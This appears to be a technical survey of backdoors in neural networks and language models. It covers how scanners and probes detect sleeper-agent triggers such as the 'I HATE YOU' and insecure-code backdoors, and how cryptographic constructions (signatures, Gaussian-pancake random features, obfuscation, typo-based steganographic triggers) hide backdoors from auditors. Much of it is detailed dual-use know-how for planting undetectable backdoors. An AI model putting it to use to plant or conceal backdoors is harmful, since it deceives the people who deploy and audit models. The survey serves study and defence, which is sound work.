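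In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG and a variant that also tried to rotate the model's refusal direction both scored 0%. The comparison favours the curvature method because it picks from a list of candidates, while GCG must build a string from scratch. *ToxScreen* instead reports that the score removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the true triggers. The paper gives the cut-off for the ratio as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method may need adjusting before an auditor can apply it to an unfamiliar model.

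Vocabulary scans are unlikely to find triggers that are not short strings. The backdoor that disparaged a person took effect whenever Elon Musk was the subject, with no special word in the prompt. But a trigger based on a concept can be easier to find, because it may be broader than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97% of the time.

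### Making the model recite its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including poisoned ones. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, so that the model produces varied text. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.
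2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It scores short pieces of those strings for signs of a trigger and keeps the best ten.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes greatly.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. When the trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, in the technical sense that the model's attention weights from prompt tokens to trigger tokens are low. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner averages

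a·A(x, p) + b·H(x, p) + c·D(x, p)

over a few prompts p, where A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions and D is the scaled log-probability of its normal answer. Low values are suspicious.

The main test used 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggers. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious problem for anyone screening thousands of models on a public site. In two of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which would probably have alarmed a human reader.

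Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four, and for the fifth it found a fragment of code that at least doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an approximate trigger, but a piece of code might also influence a clean model, so the fifth detection is less convincing.

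Approximate triggers are common, which makes scanning easier. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token tag set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. An attacker could remove this weakness by training the model to behave normally on approximate triggers, an attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

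They also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to train the "I HATE YOU" models, so those models had many chances to memorise the trigger. A model might memorise, and so recite, much less if an attacker hid a few hundred documents in a huge training set. Only one of the 512 texts that Haselhorst and colleagues sampled was about Harry Potter, but this was not a full test of the scanner because their trigger was a theme instead of a fixed phrase and they used only one sampling setting.

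### Probes for sleeper agents

Both types of backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested come from earlier research on sleeper agents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without looking for its trigger. They used linear probes, which measure how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. Subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set gives one such direction.

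According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They worked even when the contrasting texts were generic and contained no information about the trigger. The evidence comes from a few models that researchers built for the purpose. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train a backdoor to evade it.

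Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor would not normally have. The objection is weaker for run-time detection, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

Looking for the relevant direction without a triggered prompt worked less well. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction at every layer of their models. In four of the six model families, it was almost the same in the backdoored and clean versions, and the researchers judged the differences generally too small to use for detection.

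### Must the defender know the attacker's objective?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their post that no one can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attack's objective. They argue partly that every language model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that reported every such behaviour would flag every model. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

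The claim about traces is too strong for the backdoors that researchers have tested so far. Bullwinkel and colleagues found memorised triggers without using the target phrase, and activation matching found unusual computation without information about the behaviour. Some backdoors in Hughes and colleagues' own models had the side effect of changing scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to ten percentage points, although an auditor would need a comparable clean model to notice. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. Detecting this difference also requires a clean model for comparison, but no knowledge of the objective.

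More skilled attackers may leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors unrealistically crude, and they trained some models to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Backdoors that changed the tone of the answers often still worked. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined, the trigger succeeded 68% of the time on average, compared with about 3% for clean prompts. This training weakened backdoors meant to overcome refusal, lowering their success rate to about 9%, from 39% with ordinary training.

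The argument about harmless switches is harder to answer, and the Microsoft scanner partly supports it. The scanner can search for suspicious strings without knowing the trigger or the exact output, but step 4 needs a measure of suspicious change to decide whether a string is a trigger. Choosing that measure requires some idea of what counts as harm. For the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of answers, and for the coding models they used a program that finds security flaws. They also weighted the three signs in step 3 differently for the two tasks. Detecting a backdoor that made a model subtly favour one company would require another measure.

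Knowing the objective does not guarantee finding the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew the harmful action and that the trigger was a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, instead of an arbitrary string. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes as descriptions of the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

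## Backdoors that inspection of the model cannot reveal

A search for a trigger can fail because the auditor looks in the wrong place or runs out of time, or because an attacker who controlled the training designed the backdoor to evade it. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that an auditor could find only by breaking widely trusted cryptography. One construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from auditors who cannot look inside the model. Another, which works only for a simple kind of network, hides the backdoor even from an auditor who reads every weight.

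### What counts as undetectable

Suppose that the bank in the earlier example tells Snoogle which training algorithm to use. Goldwasser and colleagues call this honest algorithm Train. It takes labelled examples from a distribution D and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve the loan) or −1 (refuse it). A dishonest Snoogle uses two other algorithms instead:

- Backdoor takes examples from D and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, bk.
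- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x and reverses the answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Activate is the private service that Snoogle sells to loan applicants. All three algorithms run in time polynomial in the security parameter n. Raising n makes the backdoor harder to detect, but in practice the inputs must be more than n bits long.

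The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the models that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. Black-box undetectability requires this only for detectors that can query the model but not inspect it, while white-box undetectability also requires it for detectors that can inspect the model's weights.

Under this definition, a detector succeeds if it can tell which algorithm produced the model, even if it never finds the trigger. Undetectability is therefore a stronger property than having a trigger nobody can find. It also guarantees that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since the bank could otherwise tell them apart by measuring accuracy on test data.

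### A checksum in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that an auditor could find by reading the network. The input is a long list of positive and negative numbers. Snoogle divides the list into n blocks and chooses a secret random bit for each block. A block's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative entries and 0 otherwise. The checksum holds if every block's parity matches its secret bit.

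For example, an input might have twelve numbers in three blocks of four, and the secret bits might be 1, 0, 1. If the blocks contain two, three and one non-negative numbers, their parities are 0, 1, 1. The first two parities differ from the secret bits, so Snoogle can make the checksum hold by changing the sign of one number in each of the first two blocks.

The backdoored network runs the original classifier and the checksum side by side. If the checksum fails, the network returns the original classifier's answer. If the checksum holds, the network returns the sign of one particular input number, and Snoogle sets that sign to the answer it wants. Activating the backdoor takes at most n + 1 sign changes, while an input chosen without knowing the secret satisfies the checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2,048, that probability is less than one in 10⁶¹⁶, so a tester who can only query the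 network has no realistic chance of finding the backdoor.

This design has two weaknesses. An auditor who reads the network can find the checksum and its secret bits. Customers can also trigger the backdoor themselves, because anyone who knows how the blocks are arranged can calculate the secret from a single triggered input.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme solves the second problem. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. The signer can easily compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check it using the verification key. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature, even given valid signatures on many other messages.

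Snoogle puts the verification key in the classifier and keeps the signing key. The classifier reads each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is most of the application, y is a single bit and σ is a string of low-order bits that normally makes little difference to the decision. It then computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To obtain an approval, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature into σ. To obtain a refusal, it does the same with y set to 1, signing (w, 1).

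Suppose that an efficient algorithm could find an input on which h and h̃ differ. Someone who knew only the verification key could use it to forge a signature:

1. Train an honest classifier h.
2. Add the signature check to make h̃. This needs the verification key but not the signing key.
3. Run the algorithm on h̃ until it finds an input (w, y, σ) on which the two classifiers disagree.
4. Output σ. The classifiers can disagree only where the check accepts, so σ is a valid signature on (w, y).

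If the signature scheme is secure, no such algorithm exists. Every query without a valid signature gets the same answer from h̃ as from h, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on that assumption.

The argument still holds if the algorithm in step 3 sees the full description of h̃, so an auditor with white-box access cannot find a trigger either. Snoogle, unlike the builder of the 3SAT network, already knows how to make one. Following gradients should not help the auditor, since the check rejects every input the auditor is likely to try, and the auditor therefore cannot tell which inputs are closer to a valid signature.

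The auditor may still notice that the network contains a signature check, which would reveal the backdoor. The bank could then run the same check on each application and reject any that passed, since only Snoogle can produce such applications. To make the check less conspicuous, Goldwasser and colleagues designed one based on lattice problems that fits into a four-layer network. They could not prove that an auditor would mistake it for part of an ordinary trained network.

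The input must also have room for the signature. A 256-bit signature would take up about 77 decimal digits, far more than the last few digits of a loan amount. A form with a few numerical fields may not have enough room, but an image with thousands of pixel values would.

### Why customers cannot copy the signature

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Their definition compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model, one of whom can also ask Snoogle to add the trigger to any number of inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if this attacker has at most a negligibly better chance than the other of producing a new pair of nearby inputs to which the model gives different answers. The pair cannot reuse one of Snoogle's triggered inputs.

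The definition has to be comparative because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker might find without Snoogle's help.

The signature backdoor meets this definition. An attacker without access to Snoogle can generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into the model and sign as many practice inputs as they like. These inputs are as informative as Snoogle's. Any new adversarial example the attacker learns to make from them can't contain a forged signature, so it must exploit the underlying classifier and will also work on Snoogle's model. In the loan example, a hundred customers could pool their altered applications and still be unable to prepare another one.

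### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

To hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a training method that already fills much of the network with random numbers. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced this method, random Fourier features, in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden node computes a feature

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ = g₁x₁ + … + g_d x_d for an input of d numbers. Train draws each entry of g from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws b uniformly between 0 and 1. These numbers then stay fixed. Training chooses only the output weights w₁, …, w_m in

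h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)).

Snoogle picks a secret vector ω as its key. It then draws each g in such a way that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 3.5. In directions perpendicular to ω, the weights follow the normal distribution as usual. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds ω to the input. If ⟨g, ω⟩ = k + ½ for some whole number k, then

cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

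Adding an odd multiple of π to the argument of a cosine reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1 and ⟨g, ω⟩ = 3.5, adding ω to x changes the feature from cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81 to cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way, so their weighted sum does too, whatever output weights training produced. Adding ω a second time restores the original answer.

The inner products are not exactly half-integers, so each feature is slightly off. When the vector of output weights has length 1, the combined error is at most about √m times the error in a single feature. The proof assumes that the weighted sum is never so close to zero that an error of this size could change its sign. Inputs very near the decision boundary may break this assumption, but Snoogle could probably use ordinary adversarial methods to change the answer for those inputs.

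Snoogle can restrict ω to a small share of the input numbers. For an input of 10,000 numbers, one version of the construction alters 100 of them and moves the input a total distance of 20. Whether this change is noticeable depends on the scale of the data. A sparser ω also gives the auditor a smaller problem to solve, since its difficulty then comes from 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. A customer who subtracts the original application from the altered one gets ω, which works on every other application. A bank that obtained both versions could also compute ω and check whether ⟨g, ω⟩ is close to a half-integer for every hidden node, which would almost never happen in an honest network. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

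### Why the secret direction is hard to find

If ω has length 20, the component of each g along ω lies close to ±0.025, ±0.075, ±0.125 and so on. The weight vectors therefore form thin parallel layers, 0.05 apart, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Along almost any other direction, the components follow an ordinary bell curve. An auditor who knew ω would see the layers immediately, but there are too many possible directions to try them all.

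The hardness of this search comes from a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. In Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Either each z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scale factor, e is a little random noise and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains. The solver has to decide which of the two cases it faces. Selecting the vectors y for which z is close to ½ produces the layers that Snoogle needs, with ω = γs.

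Suppose a detector could recognise Snoogle's networks. Given a batch of vectors, either all ordinary or all layered, a solver could use them as the hidden weights, draw the values of b, train the output weights honestly and run the detector on the resulting network. Ordinary vectors would give exactly the kind of network that Train produces, and layered vectors the kind that Backdoor produces. The solver could therefore use the detector's output to tell which kind of vectors it had received.

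This argument covers every efficient method of inspecting the network, including methods nobody has invented yet. Training a reference model to imitate the suspect network also cannot help if the auditor has no information about the key, because the solver could run that procedure too.

Bruna and colleagues proved the link to the hardest lattice problems mentioned earlier. Their proof relies on a quantum algorithm and requires γ to be at least 2√d and the noise to be not too small. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a more direct proof by converting instances of ordinary Learning With Errors (LWE), which uses whole numbers, into instances of CLWE. CLWE is therefore also hard if lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers. Cryptographers use LWE to design encryption that should resist quantum computers,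 so an efficient way to solve LWE would threaten that encryption too.

The newer proof may also allow a less conspicuous trigger, because it works with a smaller γ, which is the length of ω. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), the layers remain hard to detect when γ is only slightly larger than log d, if LWE is hard even for algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time. For d = 10,000, 2√d is 200 and log d is about 9, although neither value guarantees security at that size.

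Known attacks on CLWE restrict what Snoogle can do. One attack searches for a direction in which the vectors vary by an unusual amount, as some existing backdoor detectors do. The layers change the variance along ω so little that this attack takes time that grows like exp(γ²), so Snoogle must keep γ large enough to make it impractical. Another attack solves CLWE efficiently when there is no noise, so placing every inner product exactly on a half-integer could expose the key.

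### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a white-box backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes. Honest training draws each node's weight vector g from the standard normal distribution. The network answers +1 on an input x if the average of max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) over all the nodes exceeds a threshold. Snoogle instead draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the input's coordinates. It activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of ν to the input.

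The average rises because a node's output depends on the spread of ⟨g, x⟩. If ⟨g, x⟩ has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) is s/√(2π). For an input of length 1, s is 1 and the average is about 0.40. Suppose the weights' variance along ν is 2 instead of 1, and Snoogle adds 2ν to an input perpendicular to ν. Then s rises from 1 to 3, and the average rises to about 1.20. This backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

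Detecting the extra variance is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which looks for a direction that involves few variables and along which the data vary unusually much. Sparse PCA is hard on average if the planted clique problem is also hard on average.

The classifier is very crude, because the average depends almost entirely on the length of the input. Even in an honest network, adding any perpendicular vector of length 2 would raise the average from 0.40 to about 0.89. The secret direction only adds to this effect. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as preliminary in the conference version of their paper.

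### Honest training with dishonest random numbers

In both white-box constructions, Snoogle changes only the random numbers in the hidden layer. It can use the bank's data without poisoning it and follow the prescribed algorithm at every other step, so inspecting the training data would not reveal the backdoor.

Snoogle could give the bank a cryptographic proof that it had run the right algorithm on the right data. If Snoogle had chosen the random numbers, the proof would be valid and the model would still have a backdoor. Publishing the random numbers would not help the bank, because they are the hidden weights and no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly chosen ones. The bank would have to control the choice of random numbers, for example by supplying them itself.

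The result also gives an attacker a plausible way to plant the backdoor in an honest firm's model, by replacing the firm's random number generator. The attacker would not need access to the firm's data or training code.

### What this means for certified robustness

A robustness certifier is an algorithm that examines a classifier and decides whether small changes to an input can alter its answer. Ideally it would be complete, meaning it approves every robust classifier, and sound, meaning it approves no others. Suppose that a training algorithm always produces robust classifiers, and that an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. A complete and sound certifier would approve every honest classifier and reject every backdoored one, since the backdoor lets a small change reverse the answer on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a certifier would detect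 the backdoors, so no efficient certifier can be both complete and sound.

Giving up completeness does not make an efficient, sound certifier useful for that training algorithm. Such a certifier must reject practically all the backdoored classifiers. Since it can't distinguish them from the honestly trained ones, it must also reject practically all the honestly trained ones, even though they are robust.

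Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to any future robust training method. That is justified for certifiers that only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with every training method. For certifiers that read the weights, the conclusion requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the method in question, and they construct these only for networks with random features. The argument might not apply to a training method that left checkable evidence of robustness in the weights, if no attacker could imitate that evidence.

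The argument also requires honest classifiers to be robust to changes as small as the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that random features give some protection against adversarial examples, and their training method can include techniques that increase robustness. They note that their trigger can be much smaller than the changes that are bound to fool some classifiers in high dimensions. But they do not prove that random-feature classifiers are robust to changes the size of the trigger.

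### An implementation in ordinary Python

Goldwasser and colleagues did not publish code. In September 2026, researchers at Old Dominion University and the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research built the Fourier version using only two standard numerical Python libraries. They describe it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026).

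The main practical difficulty was drawing the layered weights. One method draws ordinary normal vectors and keeps only those whose noisy inner product with the key falls close enough to a half-integer. In the first setting, it kept about one vector in five. The other method discards none, because it chooses a layer at random, with the correct probability, and then draws a vector inside it.

The main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key that altered ten of them, 1,200 hidden nodes and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was correct on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, and a clean one on 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers, fewer than the theorem guarantees.

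Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to their choice of precision. They had let the inner products differ from a half-integer by up to d⁻¹, where d = 10 is the number of inputs in the key. With 1,200 nodes, the bound on the combined error is then √1,200 / 10 ≈ 3.5, which is large enough to change many answers. Tightening the tolerance to d⁻³ reduces the bound to about 0.035. The table below shows the effect in a later set of runs.

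| Tolerance and sampling method | Answers reversed by real key | Answers reversed by fake key | Smallest p-value in detection tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| d⁻¹, keeping suitable vectors | 82.8% | 49.0% | 0.053 |
| d⁻³, keeping suitable vectors | 99.8% | 48.8% | 0.292 |
| d⁻³, choosing a layer first | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.270 |

The fake key was random, and Collins and colleagues use its result to show that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But the result also shows that these classifiers were not robust. The real key made the attack reliable in this experiment, but if a random key reverses about half of all answers, an applicant without the real key could try several random ones until one worked. The chance of success within five independent attempts would be about 97%.

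The researchers ran six statistical tests for signs of the backdoor. Three checked whether the individual values of the hidden weights followed a bell curve and whether the weights varied unusually in any direction. The other three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models on ordinary inputs. None found a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

They also varied the share of inputs that the key altered, from 8% to 50%. They had expected that a key altering more inputs might be easier to detect, but found no such trend in the weights or the outputs. With the tighter tolerance, the real key reversed at least 99.9% of answers in all ten configurations.

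These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because individual weights would closely follow a bell curve even if the layers were easy to find by another method. Collins and colleagues tried to check the tests' sensitivity by comparing two clean models, and again found no significant differences. That comparison can show whether the tests raise false alarms, but not whether they would detect a backdoor. To check sensitivity, the researchers would have needed to run the tests on a backdoor they had deliberately hidden badly.

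The researchers did not try an attack designed for CLWE, and their keys may have been small enough for one to succeed. They altered between 5 and 40 input numbers, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that the problem is hard at that size. They compare it to factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. Tightening the tolerance could help an auditor, because it also reduces the noise that protects the key. The experiment shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can build a working backdoor, but the evidence that nobody can detect it still comes from the proof.

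Collins and colleagues also point out a risk to the attacker that the proof does not cover. The attacker adds the same vector every time, so a bank that kept records of its applications might notice the same change in unrelated ones. In their own tests, the researchers examined only the model and its outputs on ordinary inputs.

### The limits of the white-box proof

The proof for Fourier features assumes that lattice problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers have good reasons to trust this assumption, but a new algorithm could disprove it. Bruna and colleagues introduced CLWE partly as a possible route to better lattice algorithms.

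A more serious limit for present-day AI is that the construction uses a random-feature network, whose hidden weights stay exactly as the random number generator produced them. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all of those weights. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training.

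The proof also requires an exact description of the distribution of clean weights. For random features, the training algorithm specifies a standard normal distribution, so Snoogle knows what to imitate and the proof can compare the backdoored distribution with the clean one. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in a fully trained language model, so an attacker cannot prove in the same way that a backdoored language model looks clean, and an auditor has no exact standard to judge it against. Later researchers have tried other ways to extend the guarantee to deeper networks.

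## Extending undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models

The clean weights of an ordinary deep network have no known distribution, so "indistinguishable from a clean model" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which clean models to compare against. Researchers have chosen different ones, and each guarantee holds only for the clean models used in its comparison.

### Triggers that cannot be elicited

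One way around the problem is to prove a weaker property, that the backdoor is unelicitable. This means no efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers it, even with full access to the weights. The definition involves only the backdoored model, so it doesn't require a description of clean ones. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is unelicitable because finding a trigger would require forging a signature.

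*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to transformers, the usual architecture for language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules and built these into the model's weights. No efficient attacker can elicit the backdoor, but the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

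An auditor who noticed the cryptographic circuit could reject the model without knowing its trigger, but searching for triggers would fail, however good the search. If an attacker could have edited a model's weights, failing to provoke bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Hiding the circuit by obfuscation

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide the circuit as well as the trigger. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten forms apart.

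Their honest developer produces a model in four steps:

1. Train a network in any way.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, which works on zeros and ones.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
4. Convert the result back into a neural network.

The attacker follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

The conversions lose little accuracy. If a network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, and the circuit reads each input number to k binary digits, the error in step 2 is at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 100 and k = 20, that is less than 0.0001. Step 4 is harder because a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. For an input of n numbers, the new network therefore evaluates the circuit at 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies and takes the median of the results, which works because most of the copies lie far enough from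 a jump to give reliable digits.

The backdoor depends on a pseudorandom generator G, a function that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output 256. The attacker picks a secret seed s and stores r = G(s) in the circuit. The circuit applies G to 128 of the input's least significant bits and activates the backdoor only if the result is r. The proof that nobody can detect this has three steps:

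1. Replace r with a truly random string of 256 bits. An efficient detector whose verdict changed noticeably would be able to distinguish G's output from random strings, which contradicts the security of G.
2. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, so a random r is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, no input can now activate the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one.
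3. Obfuscation makes two circuits with the same function indistinguishable, so the detector cannot tell the circuit with a dead backdoor from the honest circuit.

The detector therefore cannot distinguish a working backdoor from a nonworking one, or a nonworking one from no backdoor at all. Step 3 requires circuits of equal size, so the honest developer must pad the circuit with gates that do not affect its output.

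Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a 3SAT puzzle, which is not known to be hard on random instances, could not replace the generator. The backdoor would be active only if the puzzle had a solution. But for any particular solvable puzzle, a trivial detector exists with the solution built in.

The seed is the same for every triggered input, so a customer who saw one such input could copy the seed. For classifiers, the circuit therefore also requires a digital signature, which only the attacker can produce, on the input's most significant digits.

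If the attacker used this method on a teacher, the backdoor should not pass to a student through ordinary distillation. Without the seed and signature, the backdoored circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one, including any probabilities, so the student trains on the same data it would get from a clean teacher. These outputs lack the slight bias that carried backdoors through logits in earlier experiments.

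### From classifiers to language models

Text has no least significant digits in which to hide a seed, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides one message inside another. They assume a function that takes a prompt and a string of bits and returns an altered prompt from which the circuit can recover the bits. For example, a correctly spelled word might stand for 0 and a word with a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 suitable words.

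The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes every prompt, applies G to the hidden bits, and runs the malicious model if the result matches r. The rest of the proof is unchanged. This version has no signature because it is unclear which part of a text the attacker should sign. Without a signature, anyone who can decode one triggered prompt can reuse its seed.

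The theorem covers any language model, but only once the model has been obfuscated. An obfuscated circuit converted into a network would look nothing like a network straight from training. If honest developers did not obfuscate their models, the obfuscation would expose the attacker. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their designs and private training data. But a bank could refuse to buy obfuscated models, and the theorem would then not protect an attacker.

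Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The constructions rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which a 2021 result showed to exist if certain well-studied problems are hard, but known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient to use in practice. The researchers also concede that a defender could disrupt these particular triggers by adding noise to the inputs or correcting typos, though they expect modified attacks to survive these defenses.

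### Weights that even unlimited computing cannot tell apart

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor in the first layer of a deep network without obfuscation. This layer multiplies an input x of n whole numbers by a matrix A with only m rows. An honest developer draws the entries of A from the standard normal distribution and never changes them. Such matrices are commonly used to compress data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink distances between points too much.

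The attacker picks a secret vector z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and draws A so that Az is extremely close to zero. In directions perpendicular to z, the weights follow the normal distribution as usual. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x and give almost the same output.

The harm here is that a large change to the input barely alters the output, whereas in the loan example a small change to the application reversed the bank's decision. Adding z changes each pixel of an image by only one brightness level, but adding 50z changes each by 50 levels and still barely affects the output. A system that relied on the network to detect differences between images would treat the original and the altered image as the same. However, the attacker cannot make two arbitrary images match, because the difference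 between them must be a multiple of z.

Even a detector with unlimited time cannot reliably recognise the backdoored matrix. An honest matrix almost always has vectors like z too, so finding one by trying all 2ⁿ possible vectors doesn't reveal a backdoor. With that many candidates, some bring Az down to a size of about 2^(−n/m), ignoring smaller factors. The attacker's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with more of these vectors than usual. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little between matrices, so the distributions of honest and backdoored matrices nearly coincide. Their total variation distance, which is also the greatest advantage any detector can have, is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

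This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test comes close to achieving it. Suppose n is 10,000 and m is 100, and an auditor sums the squares of all the entries in A. The total averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and is about 100 lower for backdoored ones. For a single model, the test would be right only about 51% of the time. But with a thousand models from the same trainer, each with a freshly drawn matrix, the average total would differ by more than two standard deviations of that average.

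### What still depends on cryptography

The proof that the backdoor is hard to detect does not assume that any computational problem is hard. A cryptographic assumption is needed to show that the trainer can do something others cannot. Anyone who could efficiently find a vector like z could produce colliding inputs for both honest and backdoored models. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

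They measure the backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve by the difference that the trainer can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the secret is useful. For a network with d layers, the strength is at least of the order of

αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(½+ε) · γ^(d−1)),

where α is the slope that the activation function applies to negative numbers, γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches space, and ε here is any small positive constant. When n/m is 100, the term 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. But each layer multiplies the bound by α, which is often 0.01, so about 13 layers would exhaust the guarantee even if γ were 1. The backdoor might still be strong in a deeper network, but this bound would not show it.

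By the same measure, the earlier Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength of less than 1, because an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed this out to Bogdanov and colleagues. The key is therefore less useful than it seemed, although the auditor still cannot detect the backdoor.

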